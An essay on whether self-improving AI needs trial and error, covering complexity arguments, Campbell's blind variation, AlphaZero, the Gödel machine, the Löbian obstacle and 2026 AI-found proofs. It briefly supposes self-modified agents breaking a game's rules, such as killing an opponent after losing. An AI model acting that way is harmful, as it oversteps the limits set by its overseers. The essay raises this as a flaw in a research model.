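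Yampolskiy assumes in passing that smarter means more complex when he describes the field's open problem as whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". Yet in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, he suggests that systems at the upper limit of intelligence, if there is one, would shrink their source code to gain speed until they found the smallest program with that level of ability, so their successors would get simpler. Shorter code isn't always faster, as the sorting routines showed, but his suggestion makes sense only if complexity and capability are different things.

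### Whether there is a universal level

The complexity of the starting program would matter much less if a program of fixed size could learn anything. Computers have a property like this, since a short interpreter can run programs of any complexity, given enough time and memory. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of capability from which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality" and tries to separate it from speed, since a machine that thinks a thousand times faster might still be unable to learn certain things.

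There are good reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but Hall is confident that they will never build an artificial chimpanzee. Half a century of attempts at self-improving AI had all stalled at a low level. Learning also depends on built-in assumptions, and stronger assumptions let a system learn faster but narrow the range of things it can learn.

Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible. He argues that evolution faces much the same problem as a self-improving program and should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. His main example is the scientific community. An individual scientist has limited memory, dies, and may be stuck with the wrong assumptions, but the community can try many sets of assumptions and eventually find some that fit. He sees no upper limit on what science can learn in the long run, and a machine with human-level intelligence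 could imitate a whole community.

This is a plausible answer to the idea that every system's original design limits how far it can improve. It is less useful for deciding how a closed system could improve, because science constantly takes in new observations. It also doesn't favour design over selection. On Hall's account, the community overcomes its members' limits partly by searching among their different assumptions, which sounds a lot like trial and error. But the community searches because nobody knows the right assumptions in advance, not because of how complex scientists' brains are.

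Hall also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines to find a way past what he called the "complexity barrier". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann says that machines below a critical size produce only degenerate offspring, while larger ones can produce offspring "more complex and of higher potentialities". If "complex" meant Kolmogorov complexity, the claim about larger machines would be false for any machine working without input, because its offspring could exceed its own complexity by no more than a small constant. Von Neumann evidently meant something closer to what a machine can build or do.

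### Evolution under the same limit

The bound applies to every program, including one that runs an evolutionary process, so it would not favour evolution even if intelligence required complexity. Yudkowsky describes a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete for a fixed number of generations and prints the winner. The winner might look extremely intricate, but if the program uses no outside source of randomness, its code completely describes the winner, which can therefore be at most slightly more complex than the code. The complexity argument therefore can't rule out a closed system designing a better successor without also ruling out its evolving one.

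Random mutations do add complexity, as a defender could reply, but they add the same amount whether the mutant works better, works worse or crashes immediately. Flipping the bits at 1,000 randomly chosen places in a program of a million bits adds about 11,400 bits of complexity, because it takes that many to record which places changed. If complexity were what a system lacked, the best policy would be to flip as many bits as possible and keep every mutant.

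Most evolutionary programs don't use true randomness. They use pseudo-random numbers, which a short formula calculates from a starting value called a seed. With a 64-bit seed, a run of any length adds only 64 bits of complexity for the seed and a few more for the number of generations. Such runs still find better programs, so the improvement comes from testing many candidates and using the results, not from the extra complexity.

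A change made for a reason may add very little complexity. If a program removes every calculation whose result is already known, that one rule describes all the changes, even if there are thousands. Deliberate changes may therefore add less complexity than random mutations while improving the program more.

### A program that learns by playing itself

Games provide a good test, because a program can have a complete description of its task from the start. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For each move, a search looked ahead, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the moves the search had preferred and to the results of the games. The improved network made the next searches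 better, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

Suppose a program of this kind takes a million bits, including the rules and the seed for its random numbers, and trains a network with ten million settings of 32 bits each. The trained network fills 320 million bits. If the program always produces the same result, the network's complexity is still only about a million bits, plus a few dozen to specify how many games it has played. A beginner that has played one game and a champion that has played a billion differ in complexity by about 30 bits at most, but the champion would win every time because of the enormous amount of computation that went into training it.

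So a closed loop can greatly increase a program's skill with almost no increase in its complexity, contrary to the argument from complexity. This doesn't show that the loop could manage without trials, because the program learned by playing games and seeing what worked. Training calculated which way to adjust each setting, so the changes weren't blind, but the calculation needed the results of those games. This case is closest to the middle claim.

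It is also not a clear case of recursive self-improvement. The rule for adjusting the network stayed the same throughout, and the program became better at Go without becoming better at designing Go programs. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky cites the fast progress of Go programs as a capability gain that did not involve "seed AI", his term for a system built to improve itself.

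Games also show why a program might need trials even when it already has all the relevant information. In noughts and crosses, a program can work out a perfect strategy by examining every possible continuation, without playing any practice games. The same method would work for chess and Go, whose rules also determine the best move in every position, but no computer could finish the calculation. A program can still become very good at chess or Go by playing practice games and learning from them.

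## The view that all foresight comes from earlier selection

The philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Donald Campbell made an older case for trial and error that, unlike Mahoney's, doesn't depend on mathematics about complexity. They wanted to explain how people and other animals come to know anything. Popper thought that knowledge grows by conjecture and refutation. Someone guesses at an explanation, tests it, and gives it up if it fails. As Kronfeldner explains in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* (2009), Popper was arguing against the idea that observations stamp true beliefs on a passive mind.

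Campbell set out his version in 1960, in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He considered the line of descent from a virus-like ancestor to a modern physicist, which accumulated an enormous amount of knowledge without anyone outside supplying it. He argued that any step that added to this knowledge had to go beyond what the organism already knew and could foresee. The successful steps must therefore have been as blind as the failures, and only the environment determined which ones succeeded.

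Campbell's last paper, published after his death in Evolution and Cognition (1997), restates this as a "Basic Selectionist Dogma", which holds that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to every genuine increase in knowledge and every increase in the fit between a system and its environment. The weak claim is that the shortcuts many processes take contain wisdom from earlier blind variation and selection. Campbell also holds that every shortcut, while it operates, contains blind variation and selection at some level. This claim is much stronger because it concerns what a system does now as well as its history. He limits all of this to "inductive" gains, meaning those that nobody could have deduced from existing knowledge.

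### Looking before moving

In *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, Cziko (1995) illustrates the shortcuts with a blind man trying to leave an unfamiliar house. At first he can only feel his way along the walls, and he may fall down the stairs. With a cane, he can find the stairs without falling. With a device that also measures distances using infrared light and turns them into tones, he can search the whole room from where he stands. Echolocation lets a bat leave a dark cave without flying into the walls. In each case, safe trials that take little effort replace riskier, more laborious ones.

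Campbell arranged such substitutions in a hierarchy of eleven levels, starting with genetic adaptation. The next level includes creatures like the bacterium *E. coli*, which keeps swimming if conditions are improving and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. It solves problems within its lifetime but remembers nothing. Higher levels include the senses, habit, thought and imitation. For example, a scout that explores for its group saves the others from having to explore.

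Campbell admitted that sight seems out of place in a list of blind searches. Cziko defends its inclusion with the example of a hostage who slips off a blindfold and still has to look around before he finds the door. He won't look for it on the ceiling because he already knows something about houses. Natural selection also shaped his eyes, since it would have weeded out any that dangerously misled their owners. Campbell accepts that existing knowledge can narrow a search, but argues that it cannot explain what the search newly discovers.

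### Ten imagined moves

Suppose a planner imagines ten moves, uses a model of its surroundings to predict the result of each, and makes the one that looks best. Campbell would count the nine rejected moves as trials. He calls this kind of thinking "substitute trial and error". In Cziko's example, someone who wants to fit a piano into a living room imagines the sofa under the window, realises that the piano would then block the bookcase, and thinks of another arrangement without moving any furniture.

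This is selection, since the planner makes several variants, tests them and keeps the best, but it tests them against its model rather than the world. If the person remembers the room as a foot wider than it is, all ten imagined arrangements will share the mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. The simulations save nine real attempts, but they only work out what the model already implies, so by Campbell's own definition they are deductions, not inductive gains. They can still be very valuable when the model is exact, as it is in chess.

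The same distinction applies to a program choosing among ten rewrites of its sorting routine. If it simulates every instruction of all ten, it has in effect run them, as the middle claim requires. If it instead adds up the known times of the instructions in each rewrite, it can compare the ten totals without running any of the rewrites. The middle claim then depends on whether these estimates are reliable enough to count as knowledge.

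Successive ideas also may not compete with one another. Gabora (2013), discussing Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, argues that each sketch changed the standards for judging the next, so the sketches were not a generation of variants from which Picasso selected. A planner can work similarly. If its first simulated chess move shows that the king is exposed, it may then consider only moves that protect the king. It still rejects moves, but it uses what it learns from one rejection to decide what to try next.

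### What "blind" means

The most common objection to Campbell is that people's hypotheses are not random with respect to the problem. Stein and Lipton (1989), who side with Campbell, concede this in *Where Guesses Come From*. An astronomer who needs a new conjecture usually comes up with one about something astronomical, such as asteroids. Kronfeldner gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both think of the ring and judge whether the idea was any good.

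Part of the trouble is that "blind" has several meanings, which Kronfeldner separates. Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely. It is *undirected* if a variant's usefulness never makes it more likely, though other factors may. Ultraviolet light, for instance, can raise the rate of mutation without favouring helpful mutations. Biologists generally mean "undirected" when they call mutations blind. Variation is merely *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether a variant is worthwhile. Campbell said in 1974 that he had meant this last sense.

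This difference matters for self-improvement because the strong claim requires changes that are undirected, or close to it. An unjustified change can be a very well-informed guess, as long as it might fail, so it fits the middle claim. When Campbell's defenders reply that "blind" means "not guaranteed in advance", they answer the objection by giving up the strong claim.

His original argument supports only the more modest meaning. Suppose someone has to guess ten binary digits. With no information, the first guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If the guesser knows that each digit independently has a 90 percent chance of being 1, a guess of ten 1s has about a 35 percent chance of being right. That guess goes beyond what the guesser knows and will probably be wrong, but it is hundreds of times more likely to be right than a random one. A guess that goes beyond existing knowledge is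 uncertain, but it can still draw on that knowledge.

Campbell tried to separate the informed part of a search from the blind part. He discussed Logic Theorist, Herbert Simon's theorem-proving program, which kept any transformation that made a proposition more like the target. Campbell said that this rule applied a partial truth that was already known, and that new discoveries still required "a blind generation of alternatives". *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) records a dispute between two sympathetic readers about what he meant. One thinks a rule counts as blind if it might be wrong, and the other thinks only the search that remains after applying the rule is blind. The second reading is hard to apply to the ten digits, because the guesser's information affects every digit but settles none of them, so no part of the search is left over for blind guessing.

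Stein and Lipton have a subtler defence. They compare the rules that guide a scientist's guesses to a half-wing, which was no use for flying but may have helped an animal trap insects. Natural selection kept it for that reason, and it then made a full wing possible. Evolution thus also has a kind of guidance, which earlier blind variation produced. Kronfeldner replies that they have confused two kinds of bias. A half-wing limits which new forms can appear, but the advantages of flight don't make the right mutations more likely. Kekulé's knowledge did make the right hypothesis more likely, because the hypothesis fitted what he knew, so his guess wasn't blind, however he came by that knowledge.

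Perhaps the blind variation happens unconsciously. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described lying awake after drinking black coffee and feeling ideas collide until pairs locked together. He suggested that the unconscious mind forms huge numbers of combinations and lets only the promising ones into awareness. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Seifert and colleagues that count against this. If unconsciously combining ideas produced insights, a longer break from a problem should have produced more of them, but changing the length of the break made no difference. Insights became considerably more likely only when people had reached an impasse and then came across a chance clue. The experiments give no reason to believe in this unconscious process, though they don't rule it out.

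### Results without rejected variants

Calculation doesn't seem to involve selection. Someone who multiplies 37 by 24 can add 740 and 148 to get 888 without trying other answers first. Campbell can accept this because he excludes deduction, but that exclusion makes his argument harder to apply to AI. A program that deduces a shorter sorting routine from the old one has improved, whether or not the gain counts as "inductive".

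Measurement is a more direct problem for Campbell's view, because it brings in information that nobody could have deduced. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Cziko points out that a person can put a blank key into a lock and use the marks the lock leaves on it to cut a key that fits, without going through a series of rejected keys. Cziko calls such processes "instruction", as opposed to selection, and concludes that Campbell "does go too far" if he thinks every process that produces fit must work by selection.

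Cziko also counts the training of neural networks as instruction. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how the network's error would change if each setting changed slightly, then moves all the settings in the direction that should reduce it. Suppose a network has a single setting *w* and its error is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1, the error is 4 and the slope is −4, so *w* should increase. Multiplying the slope by a step size of 0.1 gives a move of 0.4, to *w* = 1.4, where the error is 2.56. The method didn't have to try 0.9 and 1.1 to see which was better. In a network with millions of settings, it can calculate all the slopes together, whereas testing one random mutant gives only a score.

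So gradient descent is directed, and an ordinary step doesn't involve selecting among versions of the network. Like AlphaZero's training, it isn't recursive self-improvement, but Campbell's dogma is supposed to cover every increase in fit. Gradient descent does depend on trials in another sense, because in real training nobody has a simple formula for the error. The system has to run the network on examples and compare its answers with the right ones before it can calculate a slope. Even then, the next step may increase the error. With a step size of 1.1, *w* would jump from 1 to 5.4 and the error would rise to 5.76.

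Gradient descent is often combined with selection. Engineers may train with several step sizes and keep the best, and Cziko notes that a network stuck with a poor solution may have to start again from new random settings. If each step of gradient descent counts as blind because it might make things worse, then the word applies even to a method that calculates the direction of every change.

### Brains, engineers and evolution

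Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* is an imaginary argument between a Skeptic and a Believer about whether early humans will design things much faster than evolution does. The Skeptic assumes that the only way to learn how good a design is is by running millions of tests. The Believer answers that brains use abstraction, so they can learn something about untried designs from the results of a few others, and then jump straight to a much better design.

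This advantage is real, but it isn't clearly a difference in kind. Evolution also benefits somewhat from the tendency of similar designs to perform similarly, since most new variants are close to organisms that survived. But it can't work out why they survived and apply the reason elsewhere. When a commenter asked how this was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it wasn't. Another commenter objected that the space of all possible programs has no general pattern for a mind to exploit. A third replied that programmers search that space too, and do very well by keeping to the part that high-level programming languages make easy to reach.

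In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves, much as the Wright brothers designed an aircraft without breeding generations of flying machines. The algorithm would then acquire most of its knowledge by learning. He rejects the analogy in which an automated search, such as gradient descent, does most of the design work and produces an intelligent program that its makers don't understand. He compares the learning algorithm's code to the human genome, with engineers in the role of evolution.

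Byrnes's main reason is the computing time that testing requires. Automated search is good at producing programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If each test takes two weeks, a supercomputer can test only 26 candidates a year, far too few for blind mutation to make progress. But Byrnes includes trial and error in what he calls "the usual engineering approach", along with studying the principles and testing hypotheses. He gives good reasons to doubt the strong claim but no reason to think that engineers could do without tests.

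### Whether the weak claim is empty

If looking, thinking and calculating all count as selection, or as products of it, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Cziko takes this objection seriously. Campbell sometimes wrote that new knowledge "of necessity" requires searching blindly, a claim that looks true by definition. Cziko cites the reply that the theory rules some things out, since we can imagine a world where people gain knowledge through prayer or by passively absorbing it from their senses. Kronfeldner agrees that it excludes perfect foresight and passive copying, but she thinks a theory that says only that ideas may fail, so that people have to select among them, explains very little about how anyone gets good ideas.

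The weak claim has some content, because it is about history and could be false. But it allows for a machine that never runs another trial, and a successor doesn't have to repeat its parent's history. Cziko observes that copying a program onto another computer gives the second machine all the abilities that went into the program, without any new variation or selection.

Foresight can fail when conditions change, but this practical concern does not depend on the claim that all foresight comes from earlier selection. Cziko gives the example of astronomers who assumed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, which was useful at first but which Copernicus had to discard. Similarly, a program that has learned which changes improve small neural networks might be wrong about large ones. That is a good reason to test its proposals on large networks, and it would be equally good if the program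 had got its rules from measurements or a textbook.

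## The view that proof or understanding can replace trials

A system could try to prove that a change will help instead of testing it. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes such a system, called the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

Schmidhuber has a good reason to want fewer tests. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime, the only complete test of a program is to run it for a lifetime, so a machine could test only one program. Shorter tests are possible, but then someone has to justify predicting a program's performance over ten years from its first hour. Some of Schmidhuber's earlier systems changed themselves first, measured their rewards afterwards, and undid any change that had not led to a lasting increase.

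### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to both. It works from axioms that the designers supply, which describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
- what instructions and actions cost, and which inputs count as rewards
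- what the designers know about the environment, such as a set of probability distributions that might govern it
- the machine's starting state, including all its code
- the machine's utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life

The remaining axioms are the usual ones of logic, arithmetic and probability. The machine can contain a description of its own code without circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing itself.

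The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory, so it can't introduce an invalid step. The searcher works in phases, each with about twice as much time as the last, and gives shorter techniques a larger share of that time. In the tenth phase, a technique with a starting probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a single step.

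A technique can also write a candidate rewrite. The machine carries it out once a technique has proved this statement:

u(make this rewrite now) > u(carry on without it)

Here u is the expected utility. The condition is stricter than it looks because carrying on includes searching for other rewrites. Suppose the machine receives 1 unit of reward per step and has 100 steps left. A rewrite that doubles its reward but deletes the proof searcher would yield a total of 200. If the searcher would have found a way to triple the original reward ten steps later, waiting would yield 10 + 270 = 280, so the first rewrite fails the condition. A rewrite that doubles the reward and keeps the searcher running would yield 20 + 270 = 290, so it would be worth making immediately.

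Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine's rewrites globally optimal because, if its axioms are correct, the machine never makes a rewrite when it would do better to wait for another. A program that accepts every small gain, by contrast, can get stuck with a design that no small change would improve. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any useful rewrites or end up with the best possible program, since a machine that never changed would also satisfy it.

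The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. Making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile. The change would also be recursive self-improvement, since the next proof would take less time to find.

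### What the machine still has to try

The Gödel machine still uses trial and error, but it tries out proofs instead of successors. At first, its searcher gives shorter proof techniques more time but has almost no other basis for choosing among them. It runs the techniques and discards nearly all of them, so a defender of the strong claim can fairly say that the machine begins with something close to blind variation and selection. The middle claim is harder to defend, because the machine can prove that a successor is better before running it. The weak claim still holds, as it does with any proof.

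The search can become more selective, too. Schmidhuber describes a version that spends half its time building on the technique that produced its most recent success. The machine could also rewrite the proof searcher to try promising kinds of proof first.

Schmidhuber's design allows experiments. The machine is supposed to replace tests with proofs "whenever this is possible", but he notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out its output. The machine can run the program and use the result as a line in a proof. It might also prove that it should experiment on its surroundings. If nearly every useful proof turned out to depend on running the candidate first, the middle claim would be true in practice, even though the design doesn't require it.

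### What the machine can't prove

The most obvious problem is the time it takes to find proofs. Suppose proof techniques are made from ten possible instructions, and the shortest useful one has 30 instructions. Its starting probability is 1 in 10³⁰, so the searcher may need about 10³⁰ times as many steps as the technique itself. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, this would take about a million years, even if each instruction ran only once. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher is as fast as any technique up to a constant factor, which in this example is about 10³⁰. The machine might later reduce this factor, but it would have to find its first useful proof at the original speed.

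Other improvements can't be proved, however long the machine searches. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Legg's result about highly general predictors is a related limit. A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much in such cases either, but this is unconvincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes they can't prove will help. The later Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement and tests its rewrites instead.

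A proof also can't correct a mistake in the axioms. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that has to avoid hunger. It is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at half past. The machine doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that it should change its plans and set off now. If the shops closed at eight that day, the proof would still follow from the machine's axioms, but the machine would go hungry.

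The designers could assume less, for example only that the environment follows some computable rule. Their axioms would then be more likely to be true, but the machine could prove less from them. To prove anything about the shops, it needs information about closing times, which somebody has to get by observation. So proof may save the machine from trying out a successor, but somebody still has to find out what the world is like.

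### Expecting success without predicting each move

Mahoney thought a system couldn't understand a successor it couldn't predict. But it's often possible to know how something will turn out without knowing the steps along the way. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two opposite sides, and the game can't end in a draw. The mathematician John Nash found a short proof that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, since an extra stone never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

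A program that examines every possible continuation will therefore always win at Hex if it moves first and has enough time. We can be certain of this without predicting any of its moves or watching it play, because the proof relies only on the program's goal and its exhaustive search.

Nobody has a proof like this for practical chess programs, but their designers can still have good reasons to expect them to win. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Its designers then roughly doubled its speed and improved its knowledge of chess. They couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves or predicted the program's moves, but they had reason to think the new version would be stronger. It won the rematch in 1997.

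Their reasons came partly from experience. Looking further ahead generally helps in chess, but around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau described artificial games in which it leads to worse moves. Designers know that chess isn't like those games largely because earlier chess programs got stronger when they searched more deeply. People gained this understanding from trials, but it lets them make predictions about programs that haven't played yet.

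The trial may be the weaker evidence. Deep Blue won two games of the rematch, lost one and drew three. If two players are equally strong, each has a 50 percent chance of winning at least two of three decisive games, so this result alone is very weak evidence of which was better. The middle claim is false if it means that nobody can have good grounds for confidence in an improvement before testing it. If it means that nobody can be certain before testing, the same is often true after a test.

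### The Löbian obstacle

The proof about Hex is simple partly because the program only follows the rules of a game. It's harder to reason about a successor that itself decides what to do by proving things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent is one whose successors make decisions by the same rule it uses, like a tile that repeats across a floor.

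Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

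The agent can't prove step 2 from T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S. If T could prove this implication for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and so it would prove 0 = 1. The agent can therefore approve only those actions of its successor that it can prove safe individually, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work things out for itself.

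The agent could use a stronger system, T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor couldn't approve another one like itself. An agent whose system added a hundred such axioms, each covering the system built so far, could have a hundred generations of successors, each with a weaker system than its parent.

This seems to be a problem for the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber says that the proof for one rewrite also shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. If the rewritten machine keeps making changes based on proofs from the same axioms, the original machine needs some reason to think those proofs will be right. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a related model in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They found that simple approaches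 either prevent an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites or let it put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point might prove that its successor will make sure the button is pressed, and so leave the task to the successor, which reasons in the same way.

Researchers have since found partial answers. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a version of step 2 into a working proof assistant, but they had to add a very strong axiom about infinite sets. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it does more computation. It also learns to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later assign a statement a probability of 90 percent, it assigns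 about that probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm never has to prove that its later conclusions will be true. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

The Löbian obstacle gives little support to the view that self-improving AI must advance by trial and error. Testing a successor on a million decisions wouldn't show that its reasoning will be sound on the next one. Mathematicians can't prove from their usual axioms that those axioms are consistent, but they use them anyway, partly because nobody has found a contradiction in a century of work. An agent could have similar confidence in its successor's logic, even if it had never run the successor.

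### A better Fourier transform

Proof has recently improved one of the most widely used algorithms, the fast Fourier transform. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each frequency in a signal, such as a recorded sound, from *n* samples. The obvious method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

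In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm very slightly faster than the FFT. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999 and doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. On 24 November OpenAI proved that linear circuits need at least a constant times n√(log n) operations, and that some circuits come within a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log n of that bound. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that every operation in a linear circuit adds two earlier values after multiplying each by a constant.

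The better circuit starts from a simpler transform that uses only plus and minus signs. If the circuit processes many inputs together, with the signs suitably shifted, a fairly simple polynomial gives the right answer almost everywhere. The construction identifies in advance the few places where the polynomial fails and corrects them separately. The proof shows that the circuit works and how many operations it needs, without anyone building it. If the goal is fewer operations, this is another counterexample to the middle claim.

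Trials could never have established the lower bound. Even if someone tested a trillion circuits without finding a better one, the next might be better. Decades of failure had misled people about a closely related problem, multiplying large whole numbers. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication too, until OpenAI's October release included a faster method.

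OpenAI also wrote the Fourier proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Maier reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it in about four hours and found no gaps or added axioms. Ikesan also tested the evaluator, rather than the algorithm, by changing the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the check failed as expected.

The new method might not save any time in practice. With a million samples, √(log n) is roughly 4.5, compared with roughly 20 for log n. Maier concludes that a perfect implementation would be at most four to five times faster, and constant factors might wipe out even that gain. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data, which is a large part of the running time of real programs. As with the sorting routines, someone would have to run the algorithm or have a good model of the hardware to know whether it was actually faster. The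 discovery would count as self-improvement only if the system that made it then used the algorithm to improve itself.

### How such proofs are found

A proof can certify a result that someone found by trial and error. A mathematician might try a thousand constructions, then prove that the last one works, and the finished proof needn't include the other 999. The Lean certificate for the Fourier transform therefore doesn't establish how OpenAI's model arrived at the result.

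OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how this kind of search works, although the November result may have come about differently. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Of those results, 63 percent were full solutions, which is a success rate of about 6 percent across all the problems. But the failures were attempts at different problems, not rejected variants of the successes.

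*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At 500 words to a page, even a million tokens would fill about 1,500 pages, which leaves plenty of room for false starts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts at ten of the problems.

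However many attempts the model made, they can't have been blind. A blind search for a technique with only 30 instructions would take about 10³⁰ tries, and these proofs are far longer than 30 instructions. To find them within 20 million tokens, the model must have had a very good way of choosing which ideas to try. It may have acquired this through training, as the weak claim predicts, but the strong claim can't explain how it found the proofs.

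Having a proof is also different from understanding it. Harvey remarks that OpenAI's employees mostly don't understand the papers they released. They can still know that an algorithm is better, because a computer has checked the proof, but they can't learn from that check alone what to try next. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them for many other things. The November papers already reuse one idea. According to Maier, the same way of measuring matrices underlies both the lower bound for the Fourier transform and a new result on how fast matrices can be multiplied.

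## Whether a system can recognise a successor smarter than itself

A proof checker can confirm that a new algorithm takes fewer steps because "fewer steps" has an exact meaning. A self-improving system would usually need some other method to judge its successors, because "smarter" has no exact meaning. Mahoney doubted that such a method could exist. In June 2008 he argued, among other objections, that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent reliably "would already be that smart".

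If a system couldn't recognise a successor smarter than itself, it couldn't design one, and it couldn't pick one out of a thousand random variants either. Something outside the system would have to select it, as the environment does in biological evolution. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about complexity.

### The exchange on SL4

Stuart Armstrong responded to Mahoney's challenge on the SL4 mailing list, where Mahoney had posted it. He offered a crude model in which agents with artificial limits improve themselves without evolution, and he thought there were approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He admitted there was a "big hole" between the two, because a model of very simple agents doesn't show that machines at or above the human level could improve in the same way.

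Mahoney replied that the limited agents would have to tell whether their offspring had lost the limitation. Even then, they could only get back to the level of the agents Armstrong started with. In a proper model, the parent alone would decide which of its offspring were better. Mahoney was also not satisfied with tests such as winning an election or producing a hit film. These rely on large groups of people, who he thought were collectively more intelligent than any individual, and nobody could use them to test for an intelligence greater than all of humanity's.

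He then tried to build a better model from problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. His examples included factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, proving theorems, finding a shorter program that prints a given snapshot of Wikipedia, and winning at chess. In the chess version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well.

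Mahoney found several faults in his own proposal. An altered copy might break the rules, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. The agents might also solve chess, leaving no room for further improvement. Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid that limit, but he objected that no problem is provably hard. People believe factoring is hard only because many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds may be only slightly more intelligent than they are. A problem that is hard in general can also have easy cases. Finding numbers in a list that add up to zero can be very difficult, but the answer is obvious for the list −1, 1, 2, 3, 4. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

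### A judge that can't solve the problem

A system can recognise a successor that is better than it at factoring. Suppose the parent can find factors only by trying every number from 2 to 1,000. After making its successor, it picks the primes 1,009 and 1,013, multiplies them, and gives the successor 1,022,117 to factor. Given only the product, the parent could not have factored it, because both primes are above 1,000. But it can construct the problem, since it only has to try divisors up to 31 to confirm that 1,009 and 1,013 are prime, and it can check the successor's answer with a single multiplication. If the successor factors fifty numbers like this, the parent has strong evidence that the successor is better at factoring.

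Mahoney's argument would work if time didn't matter. Anyone who can check a factor can also find one by trying every number, so with unlimited time a good judge is also a good solver. Checking the product of two 1,000-digit primes takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the school method, but trying every possible factor takes around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ divisions, which is more than the whole universe could have done by Lloyd's estimate.

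Factoring also doesn't have to be provably hard, because the parent only needs problems that it can't solve itself in the time allowed. If the successor has discovered that factoring is easy, it has still improved.

Mahoney also worried that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200. An IQ score measures how rare a result is among people. On the usual scale, a score of 200 would occur about once in 76 billion people, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on. A contest between parent and successor doesn't have this limit, because it compares them directly.

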